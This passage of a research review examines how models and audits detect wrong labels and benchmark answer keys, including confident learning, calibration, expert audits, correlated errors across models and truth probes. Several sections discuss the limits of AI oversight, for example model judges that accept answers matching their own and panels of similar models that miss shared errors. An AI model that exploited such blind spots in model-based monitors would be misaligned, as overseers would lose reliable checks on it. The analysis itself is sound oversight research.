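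Chong and colleagues also looked for natural errors in film and product reviews, and had five crowd workers judge each flagged label. They compared the reviews that confident learning flagged with its simpler model against an equal number of reviews with the highest loss. Among film reviews, 69% of those with the highest loss had wrong or disputed labels, compared with 41% of those flagged by confident learning. For product reviews, the figures were 66% and 51%.

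The majority errors were the hardest to find relative to chance. With 20% of the labels wrong, checking labels at random would give a precision of 20%, so a precision of 48% is less than two and a half times chance. When 5% of the tweet labels were wrong, a precision of 66% was about 13 times chance. Random flips produced high, distinctive losses, whereas the losses on human errors overlapped with those on correct labels.

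Because models learn some of the human errors, a noisy test set can also be misleading. A model trained on the majority labels for tweets matched 89% of the majority labels in the test data but only 82% of the experts' labels. Chong and colleagues then corrected the test labels with the highest losses, up to the number of errors, but the measured accuracy was still 88.5%. With 5% errors from individual annotators, the same correction brought measured accuracy to within 0.1 points of the true accuracy.

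### Faulty labelling rules

George and colleagues compared detection methods on 19 text and tabular datasets labelled by crude automatic rules, like the film-review rule that Lang and colleagues tested. The rules got between 3% and 50% of the labels wrong. For comparison, the researchers also gave each example a 30% chance of getting a random label, which was sometimes the correct one.

Errors from the rules were usually harder to handle than random errors. A method's performance on random errors also showed no clear correlation with its performance on the rules' errors in the same dataset. Methods ranked by how well they handle random errors may therefore rank differently with a real supervisor.

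In one test, George and colleagues replaced the 10% most suspicious labels with correct ones and then trained a classifier. On most datasets, its loss was lower than when they corrected a random 10%. The result supports sending flagged labels to an expert, but it does not show that replacing them with the model's own answers would work, because the replacements in this test were correct.

In another test, they dropped the most suspicious examples. They chose how many to drop by trying different cut-offs and measuring each resulting classifier on a validation set, which is data kept aside for such choices. When the validation labels were correct, dropping examples usually gave a better classifier than keeping everything. When the validation labels came from the same faulty rules as the training labels, there was no gain, and the best-scoring choice was usually to drop nothing, because a classifier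 that copies the rules' errors scores well on labels containing those errors. George and colleagues question whether a developer who has clean labels should use them to choose a cut-off rather than to train the model.

Finding more errors did not always produce a much better classifier. Detection accuracy correlated only mildly with the final classifier's performance, partly because the methods tended to remove too many examples from rare classes.

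### Calibrating the detector

A model trained on few examples of a class is often underconfident about it, so correct labels in that class look suspicious. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, tried to fix this by calibrating the model before computing its suspicion scores. They used a small set of correctly labelled examples to adjust its probabilities to match the observed frequencies.

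In a collection of text messages where about 10% were spam, the five most suspicious labels before calibration were all "spam", and two of them were wrong. After calibration, three of the top five were wrong, including two spam messages labelled as legitimate. Across the 19 datasets, calibrated methods no longer removed a disproportionate number of examples from rare classes.

Chibane and colleagues tested four detection methods with two ways of calibrating each. Depending on the combination, calibration lowered the final classifier's loss on 12 to 16 of the 19 datasets and raised it on one to four. For the method based on confident learning, one form of calibration lowered the loss on Yelp reviews from 0.54 to 0.31, the same loss that removing exactly the wrong labels would have given, and raised accuracy averaged over the classes from 69% to 86%. But the median reduction in loss over all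 19 datasets was only 0.02. These figures describe the final classifier, so they do not measure how much the precision or recall of detection improved.

Calibration began to help with a few dozen correctly labelled examples, and using more than a few hundred added little. Calibrating on examples labelled by the faulty rules gave about the same results as not calibrating.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

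Most examples in these datasets are easy, so a random flip usually puts a wrong label on an easy example, and the model confidently contradicts it. Real supervisors make more of their mistakes on hard examples, where the model is also less sure. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), an independent labeller disagreed with the given multiple-choice answer in 33 cases. In 18 of them, it chose the option most easily confused with that answer, about twice as often as chance would predict. The paper estimates that having 3.5% of labels wrong lowers accuracy by 1.3 points if the errors are confusions of this kind and by 0.1 points if they are random.

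Even when errors are designed to depend on the example, results can vary with how researchers create them. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* degrades the inputs to create ambiguity. This exposed failures in two popular methods for training on noisy labels. Those failures did not appear when simulated fallible raters made mistakes at similar rates.

Confident learning can perform very differently when nobody has planted errors, as with the original CIFAR-10 labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) compared its flags on the 10,000 test photographs with labels from about 50 people per photograph. Each photograph was scored from 0, if everyone chose the dataset's label, to 2, if everyone chose the same other label. More than 30% of the flagged photographs scored 0, so those flags were almost certainly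 false.

Fewer than 25% of the photographs Zhang and Evans flagged scored above 0.5, however many they flagged. A photograph scores at least 1 if more people choose another label than choose the dataset's, so the precision for errors that people would recognise was also below 25%. Precision was low partly because the original labels contain few errors. The comparison also shows a flaw in the planted tests, which treat the original labels as correct and so count a flag on a natural error as a false positive.

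These methods can also fail when natural errors are too common and too consistent. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of 400,000 labelled documents whose creators never specified the boundaries between some categories. The training, validation and test data therefore contain the same kinds of errors. A model trained on these labels learns the errors too, so confident learning misses many of them. People had to review the documents to estimate the error rate.

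## Expert audits of the labels that models dispute

Researchers who plant errors know which labels are wrong. To learn how often a model is right in disputes that arise naturally, researchers need an audit, in which someone competent rules on the labels that models contradict. Auditing the flagged labels gives the precision of the flags. It gives recall only if the auditors also check labels that no model disputed, or can compare the flags with a separate list of errors. Auditors who know which answer is the label and which is the model's may favour one of them, so an audit is more convincing if they don't know. Most audits so far concern benchmarks, the public tests that developers use to compare models, where the disputed label is an entry in the answer key.

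### Confidence and precision

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller's *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), an early large audit, used confident learning to flag labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Crowd workers then checked flagged labels and found that 51% were wrong on average. Precision was 20% on CIFAR-10 (54 of 275 flags) and 54% on ImageNet (2,916 of 5,440). The confirmed errors made up about 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 test labels and 5.8% of the ImageNet ones, so flags were less precise on the cleaner dataset. Recall is unknown because the workers checked only flagged labels.

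Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used language models that answered from their general knowledge instead of learning from the datasets' labels. They took 640 examples from four datasets of short texts labeled for factual consistency with a source. In one example, the source says that Hillary Clinton was the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The label was "inconsistent", but the models gave "consistent" a probability of 98%, and the experts agreed with them.

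Nahum and colleagues averaged the probabilities from an ensemble of four models, including GPT-4, each given four different prompts, and flagged every label that the average contradicted. Two of the paper's authors then judged the disputed examples in shuffled order, without seeing the label or the models' answer. They agreed on 76% of the examples before discussing them and on 93% afterwards.

The percentages in the paper imply that the ensemble disputed about 182 of the 640 labels and that 84 of those were wrong, a precision of 46%. Picking labels at random would have given a precision of at least 13%.

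| Type of text | Labels disputed | Labels found wrong | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in a dialogue | 34% | 21% | 62% |
| Claims to verify | 18% | 8% | 46% |
| Summaries | 39% | 17% | 43% |
| Paraphrases | 23% | 6% | 28% |

Precision rose with the ensemble's confidence. At low confidence, the experts sided with the label more often than with the models. Above 95% confidence, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong, but the models were also wrong in up to a third of those disputes, far more often than their confidence suggests. As the worked example showed, even a well-calibrated model is right less often in disputes than its confidence implies.

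The same pattern appeared when experts had given their ratings before the models disputed any labels. Nahum and colleagues used 1,600 summaries that both crowd workers and experts had already rated from 1 to 5. They treated the crowd's ratings as the labels and flagged those that differed from the models' rating by more than one point. The more confident the models were, the more often the experts' rating was closer to the models' than to the crowd's.

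A confidence threshold also lowers recall. The experts found wrong labels even among low-confidence disputes, where the models were usually mistaken, so a high threshold leaves those errors in the data. The audit does not measure overall recall at any threshold, because nobody rechecked the labels that the ensemble agreed with.

### Agreement among models

Agreement between several models can serve the same purpose as a high probability from one. The strongest result comes from a December 2026 preprint by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, reported in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed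 from the answer key.

Yue and Vance settled 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the second the experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had chosen. Even if the key is right on all six unresolved questions, the flags have a precision of 91%.

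One disputed question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

The verdicts came from two sources. A separate expert review, described in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), had already listed 34 of the 69 keys as wrong, independently of the twelve models' answers. Yue and Vance judged the other 35 questions and found 29 wrong keys, but EconoTimes does not report whether they did so blind.

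The earlier review had found 85 wrong keys among the 5,406 questions, which allows an estimate of recall. The twelve models unanimously opposed only 34 of those keys, so requiring unanimity would miss 51 known errors, or 60%.

Such low recall is not surprising, because a single model that agrees with the key or picks a third option prevents a flag. If each of twelve models correctly answers 93% of the questions with wrong keys, and their errors are independent, all twelve will be right on only 42% of those questions (0.93¹² ≈ 0.42). Models' errors tend to coincide, which makes unanimity more common, so the typical model in the panel may have been right on fewer than 93%.

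A model may match a wrong answer in the MMLU key because it shares the question writer's misconception. MMLU has also been public for years, so the key may have been in the model's training data. Nahum and colleagues point out that a model that has memorised a dataset is more likely to repeat the dataset's errors than to detect them.

Requiring fewer models to agree should raise recall but can lower precision. In the medical audit in *From Small to Large*, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same answer on 94 of the 107 questions that all twelve missed. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, found fault with the question or its key in 59 of those 94 (63%), and in 6 of the 13 where the models were more divided. A second reviewer's own answer matched the models' answer on 45 of the 94, so by that reviewer's judgement, replacing the key with the models' answer would have been right about half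 the time.

The auditor saw each question, the options and the key, but not the other models' answers, and it chose its own answer before rating the key. A flag counted only if the second reviewer, which was instructed to defend the key, also rejected it. Across the whole audit, 125 of the auditor's 136 flags (92%) survived. This rate measures agreement between two model-based reviews, not the precision of the flags, which clinicians would have to judge.

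To partially check recall, the researchers mixed in 60 questions that all twelve models had answered in line with the key, and the auditor flagged none of them. But a sample of 60 could produce no flags even with a true error rate of up to about 5%. All twelve models agreed with the key on 1,448 questions, so up to about 70 of those might still be faulty. The auditor may also accept a wrong key for the same reason that the twelve models did.

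Including a weaker model in a panel can make unanimity less useful. The panel in *From Small to Large* included Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 67% of the US licensing-exam questions correctly, compared with 95% for the best models. If the four leading models agreed on one answer but Llama 3.1 8B happened to choose the incorrect answer given in the key, the auditor did not examine the question.

When models dispute a key, their agreement on one alternative answer is stronger evidence of an error than their shared failure to give the keyed answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and manually reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. The review found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The other questions with very low scores were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models could not see. Because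 shared failure has so many other causes, it is weak evidence against a key. Agreement on an alternative is not proof either, since models can be unanimously wrong.

### Hard problems with keys written by experts

Two audits from 2026 suggest that specialists' answer keys for very difficult questions can be less accurate than the models' answers, although one might expect flags to be least reliable on such questions.

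FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that usually take specialists hours or days to solve. The research organisation Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians, and other experts reviewed each problem. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that a second human review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI later reported in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, and it used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate.

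In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and planned a thorough human review before changing anything. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42% of the benchmark.

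These figures don't give the precision of the flags, because Epoch has not published how many the human reviewers rejected. They do set an upper limit on recall. Assuming a third of the problems means about 117, the May flags covered at most 80% of the problems that Epoch later corrected or removed, even if every flag was valid. The rest may have had lesser faults, or faults that were found during the human review.

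The 42% is also not strictly comparable with the earlier 1 in 20, because the benchmark had grown and a revision can fix faults that a reviewer in 2024 would have accepted. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the human re-checks missed many errors. A likely reason is that reviewers rarely have days to solve a problem from scratch, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution can miss the author's mistake.

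The expert re-grading of physics benchmarks measures precision more directly. Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, on 502 questions from four benchmarks and collected the 250 for which the automatic grader rejected its answers. On two of the benchmarks, the model had up to five attempts at each question, and a question went to review only if the grader rejected every attempt. Physics PhD students attributed 143 of the rejections to a faulty question or answer key, 95 to grader error and 12 to model error.

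Excluding grading errors, which are not real disputes, 155 cases remain. The question or answer key was at fault in 143 of them (92%). This share ranged from 81% on PHYBench, which includes olympiad problems, to 100% on PRISM-Physics, a set of advanced exercises.

Some of these keys repeated a simplification that physicists often learn. One question asks whether a damped particle can ever reach its equilibrium position faster with less than critical damping, the amount usually described as giving the fastest return. The key's answer was "no" and the model's was "yes". A reviewer sided with the model, because critical damping gives the fastest return without overshooting, and a particle with less damping can reach equilibrium sooner and then overshoot it.

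Other questions could not be answered. One asked for an electron's time of flight and gave three options but no distance or speed. The model replied that the answer could not be determined from the information given, but the answer key listed 33 nanoseconds. Relabeling this question would not make it a good training example.

The physics students saw the key, the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI, all of which could have influenced them. Two students independently reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. In 19 of those, one student blamed the question or key and the other blamed the model. If all 19 had gone against the model, the question or key would still have been at fault in about 80% of the real disputes. The students' disagreement therefore does not overturn the main result, but an influence that affected all of them in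 the same direction would not show up in this calculation.

For two further benchmarks, specialists checked every question regardless of the model's answer, and outlined their own approach before reading any reference solution. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and in 21 of the 56 they examined in CritPt, which covers research-level physics.

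The check of CMT-Benchmark covered every question, so it allows an estimate of recall, which audits of only flagged questions do not. Before the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol matched the key at least once in four attempts on 36 of the 50 questions. A rule that flags a question only if the model misses it every time would have flagged the other 14, so it could have caught at most 14 of the 30 faulty questions (47%). Many of the faults were missing assumptions, and a model can match the key on such a question by guessing the assumption the author had in mind.

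### Why precision differs between audits

| Audit | What raised the flag | Who judged | What the judge saw | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller | Confident learning | Crowd workers | Both candidate labels | 51% on average | Unknown |
| Nahum and colleagues | An ensemble of four models | Two of the authors | Neither label | 46%, and over two thirds at high confidence | Unknown |
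| Yue and Vance, in EconoTimes | Twelve models agreeing on one answer | An earlier expert review and the authors | Not reported for the authors' verdicts | At least 91% | 40% of known errors |
| *From Small to Large* | Eight or more of twelve models agreeing, and none matching the key | A model, then a second reviewer | The key, but not the models' answers | 63%, counting ambiguous questions | Unknown |
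| Ansari and colleagues, four benchmarks | One model failing every attempt | Physics PhD students | The key, the model's answer and an AI review | 92% of real disputes | Unknown |

The formula for precision in the worked example explains much of the spread. In terms of odds, it becomes

precision / (1 − precision) = [*w* / (1 − *w*)] × [*a* / *e*],

where *w* is the share of wrong labels, *a* the share of wrong labels that get a flag and *e* the share of correct labels that get one. The first factor is the base rate of errors, and the second measures how well the flag separates wrong labels from right ones.

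An ordinary method of flagging errors can look excellent when many of the labels are faulty. In HLE-Physics, the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues found 86 faulty questions among 202. The model was wrong on 8 of the other 116, or 7%, and 91% of its disagreements with the answer key were on faulty questions (its precision). With the same error rate on a benchmark where only 3% of the keys were faulty, its precision could not have exceeded about 31%, even if it had disputed every faulty key.

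MMLU has far fewer errors, so its high precision must come from how rarely the models unanimously dispute a correct key. If unanimity catches 40% of wrong keys in general, then the 63 it caught on MMLU imply about 157 wrong keys, or 3% of the questions. The six unresolved disputes are then at most six false flags on more than 5,200 correct keys, or about one in 900. False flags are this rare because all twelve models must make the same mistake. By comparison, the older ensemble of Nahum and colleagues disputed about 18% of the labels that were not found wrong.

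Harder questions lead to more mistakes by the people who write the answer keys, which raises precision, and to more mistakes by the models, which lowers it. In the physics audit, the first effect was clearly larger for a leading model of 2026. The second can be larger for weaker models, or for an exam whose writers have checked it over many years.

Audits also differ in what they count as an error. In *From Small to Large*, precision on the 107 questions that every model missed is 61% if valid flags include ambiguous questions and questions with an equally good alternative answer, and 18% if they include only questions with a wrong or outdated key. Ansari and colleagues use the broader definition, and count a question as faulty even if the model's answer is also wrong. Their 92% is therefore an upper limit on how often the model was right. The figure under the narrower definition is the relevant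 one for a developer who plans to relabel.

The rule for combining experts' verdicts can change the result too. FutureHouse, a company that builds research agents, judged 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam to be wrong. According to a reply quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a single dissenting expert may be enough to flag a question. On a set of health questions, that rule raised the disagreement rate from 18% to 25%.

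The judges may be no more accurate than the labels they check. Nahum and colleagues had lightly screened crowd workers annotate the same kind of examples as their experts, and the workers' agreement was barely above chance (0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Crowd workers may be adequate judges of photographs, as in the 2021 audit, but not of whether a summary follows from its source. A model is more consistent than crowd workers and can handle harder questions, but it tends to confirm flags raised by other models that make the same errors.

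### From answer keys to training labels

In these audits, answer keys stand in for a weak supervisor's labels. The relation between base rate and precision applies directly to those labels, and it favours the method because a weak supervisor will usually make more mistakes than the author of an exam. The trade-off between precision and recall also applies. A developer who relabels only when many models agree will rarely introduce new errors, but may leave more than half of the old ones in place.

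The recall figures probably do not carry over to a weak supervisor, and are more likely to be too high than too low. Many errors in answer keys are isolated, such as a slip in arithmetic or an omitted condition, and nothing would lead a model to repeat them. But a weak supervisor's misconceptions recur, and a model that trains on the labels can learn to repeat them. The audits tested models that developers had not deliberately trained on the disputed keys, so their results apply best to flags raised before training on the weak labels, or by a separate model that never trains on them.

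The audits also cover only questions that are supposed to have one right answer. Many training labels record which of two replies a person prefers, and an expert who disagrees with such a label may have different tastes. Nahum and colleagues come closest to this case with their ratings of summaries, but they too treat the experts' ratings as the truth.

An audit can measure precision only where its judges can settle the dispute. Yue and Vance left six of 69 questions unresolved, and Ansari and colleagues lacked the specialists to review 14 of the 70 CritPt problems. The open disputes are likely to be harder than the rest, so the precision measured on the settled ones may not hold for them. This problem grows as models take on tasks that fewer people can check.

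## Measurements of errors that models share

Shared errors lower recall when a strong model has learned the same myth about antibiotics as its supervisor, because the model then agrees with the wrong label. They also lower precision when several models have learned a myth that the supervisor doesn't believe. The models all contradict a correct label, and their agreement looks like strong evidence that the label is wrong. Adding more models to the panel may not help.

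### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers on two public leaderboards. One covers 71 models on 14,042 MMLU questions, and the other covers 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of which have ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

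More accurate models shared errors more often. On MMLU, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts a rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. Having the same developer adds about two percentage points on MMLU and about seven on the other leaderboard, where sharing a base architecture adds about eight. Picking models from different companies therefore removes only a small part of the overlap in errors.

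Kim and colleagues also graded models against another model's answers instead of an answer key, much as a developer might use a strong model to check a weak supervisor. The grading model overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

Two models can agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure similarity as

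(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each samples its answer from its own output probabilities. Chance agreement is that probability for two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions would agree by chance 65% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

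Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. They also trained strong models on weak models' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The more similar the two models were on a task, the less the strong one gained from the training. The correlation was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

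Wrong answer keys could partly explain why more accurate models agree more often when both are marked wrong. If the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to make the same mistake. Such questions make up a growing share of apparent errors as models improve. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong, about the rate estimated above for MMLU, and two models err independently on four-option questions. When both contradict the key, they will give the same answer 36% of the time if each model is 60% accurate, and 73% of the time if each is 90% accurate. Wrong keys explain much less of the overlap between weaker models, and every pair on the larger leaderboard agreed more often than chance.

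Forecasting questions largely avoid this problem because later events show which answers were correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 such questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. But a high correlation doesn't necessarily mean the models share a misconception, because two sensible forecasters who both give a 30% chance to an event that then happens also make the same error.

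### How much evidence a panel provides

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. They use the formula

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Each judge was a model that chose the better of two replies, and a choice counted as an error if it contradicted the reference label. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4.

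Leading models and small ones shared few errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority verdict was less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% versus 93.3%).

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one model was right on 98% of questions, but the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

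Some agreement between models comes from the order of the answer options. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of 48 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The most frequent answer from GPT-4.1, an older model, stayed the same across orders on only 56% of them. Shuffling the options separately for each model on a panel is an easy way to reduce this agreement.

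### Unanimous answers that contradict the key

*Unanimously Wrong* had one small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, answer each question eight times. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and on 100 of those (13%) they differed from the answer key. The rate was 79% on the hardest set, which consists of expert-level questions on which the model did little better than guessing. These rates don't carry over to leading models or to panels of different models.

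The study then tested whether evidence against a unanimous answer would change it. The model wrote search queries for evidence that might contradict its answer, retrieved up to eight documents, and answered eight more times with those documents provided. In one case, a patient developed pneumonia after a week in hospital, and all eight original answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia outside hospitals. The retrieved documents covered pneumonia caught in hospital, and all eight new answers named *Staphylococcus aureus*, which matched the answer key.

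Across the three main sets, the majority answer changed after the challenge on 14–27% of the questions where it had contradicted the key and on 3–6% of those where it had matched. On MedQA, it changed on only 14 of the 100 questions scored wrong and on about 27 of the 646 scored right, so only about a third of the changed answers had been scored wrong.

The content of the documents caused most of the changes. Asking the model to reconsider without any documents changed no majority answer, and unrelated documents changed 1% of the wrong ones. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed its answers much more often. It changed 54% of its wrong unanimous answers on one set, but also up to 28% of its right ones.

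### Model errors and label errors look the same

*Unanimously Wrong* counts every unanimous answer that contradicts the answer key as a model error. An audit of the key may count the same answer as a label error, as the MMLU audit did in 63 of 69 cases. Papers also use different terms for these disagreements. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports 172 "unanimous errors" by four models on 3,000 items about writing systems. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* found 134 of 1,500 questions on which every usable model answer opposed the label in the same way, and calls them only candidates for label errors.

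These readings can lead to opposite conclusions. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, each leading judge contradicted about 8% of the reference labels. With a correlation of 0.56, any two of them would contradict the same label on about 5% of the examples. If every reference label is right, all these joint contradictions are false flags. But the same figures would arise if 5% of the reference labels were wrong and each judge erred independently on about 3% of the examples. About 98% of the joint contradictions would then be correct flags.

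Hossain and colleagues warn that biased labels could distort their estimates. When they flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation among the ten small judges rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. This result is only weakly reassuring about the leading judges, because they make far fewer errors and a few wrong labels could account for much of their apparent overlap in errors.

Only adjudication can show whether the models share an error or the key is wrong, and even then the verdict may be debatable. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families unanimously disagreed with the key on 6 of 198 GPQA questions, and a review counted four of these as real shared errors. In one of the four, the models gave an enthalpy of formation as 1,900 kJ per mole, while the key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kJ per gram. Unless the question specified the unit, an auditor could reasonably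 conclude that the question was at fault rather than the models.

The solution-checking system described in *Theoria* (2026) approved nine answers that contradicted the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam. Four model judges consistently favoured the approved answer on two of these questions and the key on one. The other six remained ambiguous, though human experts might have settled some of them.

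### A second model's surprise

A model's own probabilities give little warning when it is confidently wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose giving the answer to a second model and measuring how improbable that model finds it. Their measure, cross-model perplexity, is

exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ₜ),

where *T* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer. *p*ₜ is the probability that the second model gives to token *t* after reading the question and the earlier part of the answer. A one-token answer scores 1.1 if the second model gives it a probability of 90%, and 50 if it gives it 2%.

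Gorbett and Jana tested pairs of models with at most 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, the second model's surprise at the first model's answer was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time (chance is 50%). The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer 59% of the time. Checking a model with one of similar size from a different family worked as well as checking a weak model with a much stronger one.

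The method fails when the second model shares the error. On one set of trivia questions, Mistral-7B wrote the answers and Qwen2.5-7B read them. Qwen's surprise ranked wrong answers above right ones only 42% of the time, while Mistral's own uncertainty did so 85% of the time. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that they had similar gaps in their knowledge.

Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two answers is slower but can work better. This method did about equally well on MMLU (76% against 75% on a comparable set of pairs) and much better on school arithmetic (90% against 62%).

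If the second model reads a label instead of an answer, its surprise ranks one-token labels in the same order as the loss does. When the first model disagrees with a label, a developer could compare the second model's surprise at the label with its surprise at the first model's answer. This could expose a mistake that only the first model makes, but not a misconception that both models have learned. Gorbett and Jana tested only answers, so the precision of this check on disputed labels is unknown.

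### Ambiguous questions and rare cases

A model may also dispute an acceptable label because the question has more than one defensible answer. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from legitimate variation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it.

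By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. The other 749 were valid, an average of 1.5 per pair of sentences. The line between an error and a valid label is not always clear. In one pair, the first sentence says newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. The annotator who had chosen "contradiction" later rejected the explanation for that label, which made it an error, but two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

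Weber-Genzel and colleagues then had GPT-4 rate how well each explanation supported its label. Of the 100 labels with the lowest ratings, 46 were errors, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Methods that track each label during training found 18 to 24 errors, but they did not have the explanations. At least 43 of GPT-4's 54 false flags were on sentence pairs with more than one valid label. This share is probably higher than in most datasets, because the pairs came from a collection selected for disagreement among earlier annotators.

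Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that legitimate variation in labels often conceals real errors, so a developer can't simply ignore flags on examples with several valid labels. Accepting several answers is sometimes a better response. *The Shared Word* (2026) tests models on Dutch puzzles in which one word must fit three clues. Some answers marked wrong fitted all three, so the researchers reviewed every answer that occurred at least six times and added the valid ones to the key. Replacing the key's answer with the model's would only have swapped one valid answer for another.

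Models can also wrongly flag a correct label because the case is rare. A doctor may correctly label antibiotics as the treatment for a flu patient who has also developed bacterial pneumonia. A model that answers as it would for a typical flu patient will dispute the label. Several models may do so together, since they have all seen many more typical cases. In the same way, the eight answers about the hospital patient gave the usual cause of pneumonia and overlooked the week in hospital.

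A model's failure on an unusual example is therefore weak evidence of a wrong label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines photographs that researchers selected because a classifier failed on them. A human check found wrong labels on 41% of the photographs, but relabelling them all with the classifier's answers would also have replaced the labels on the other 59%. Two models that judged the same labels missed about a third of the errors that the human check found.

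## Truth probes as a check on labels

The checks described so far compare a label with a model's answer, so they miss any error that the model has learned to repeat. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on labels from a supervisor who believes that antibiotics cure viral illnesses. The model may start answering "true" to "Antibiotics cure the flu" while its activations still represent the statement as false. A truth probe could then flag the label as a possible error even though the model's answer matches it.

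This works only if the model had learned the truth before fine-tuning. If it learned the myth from its pretraining text, the probe will probably classify the statement as true as well. Fine-tuning must also leave the model's knowledge in place and change only how the model turns it into an answer. When both conditions hold, a probe can help even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) points out that the probe's errors only need to differ from those of the model's answers and of the human labellers.

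### Training a probe on known answers

The simplest kind of probe is supervised. The developer collects statements known to be true or false, runs each through the model, and records the activations at the last token in one of the model's layers (its successive stages of computation). This gives a list of typically a few thousand numbers, *h*, for each statement. Logistic regression then finds weights *θ* and a constant *b* for the formula

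P(true) = σ(*θ* · *h* + *b*),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and statements further along it get a higher probability of being true.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether such probes create the distinction between true and false statements themselves or find it in the model. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the same probes reached only 0.50 to 0.58, so the distinction came from the model's pretraining.

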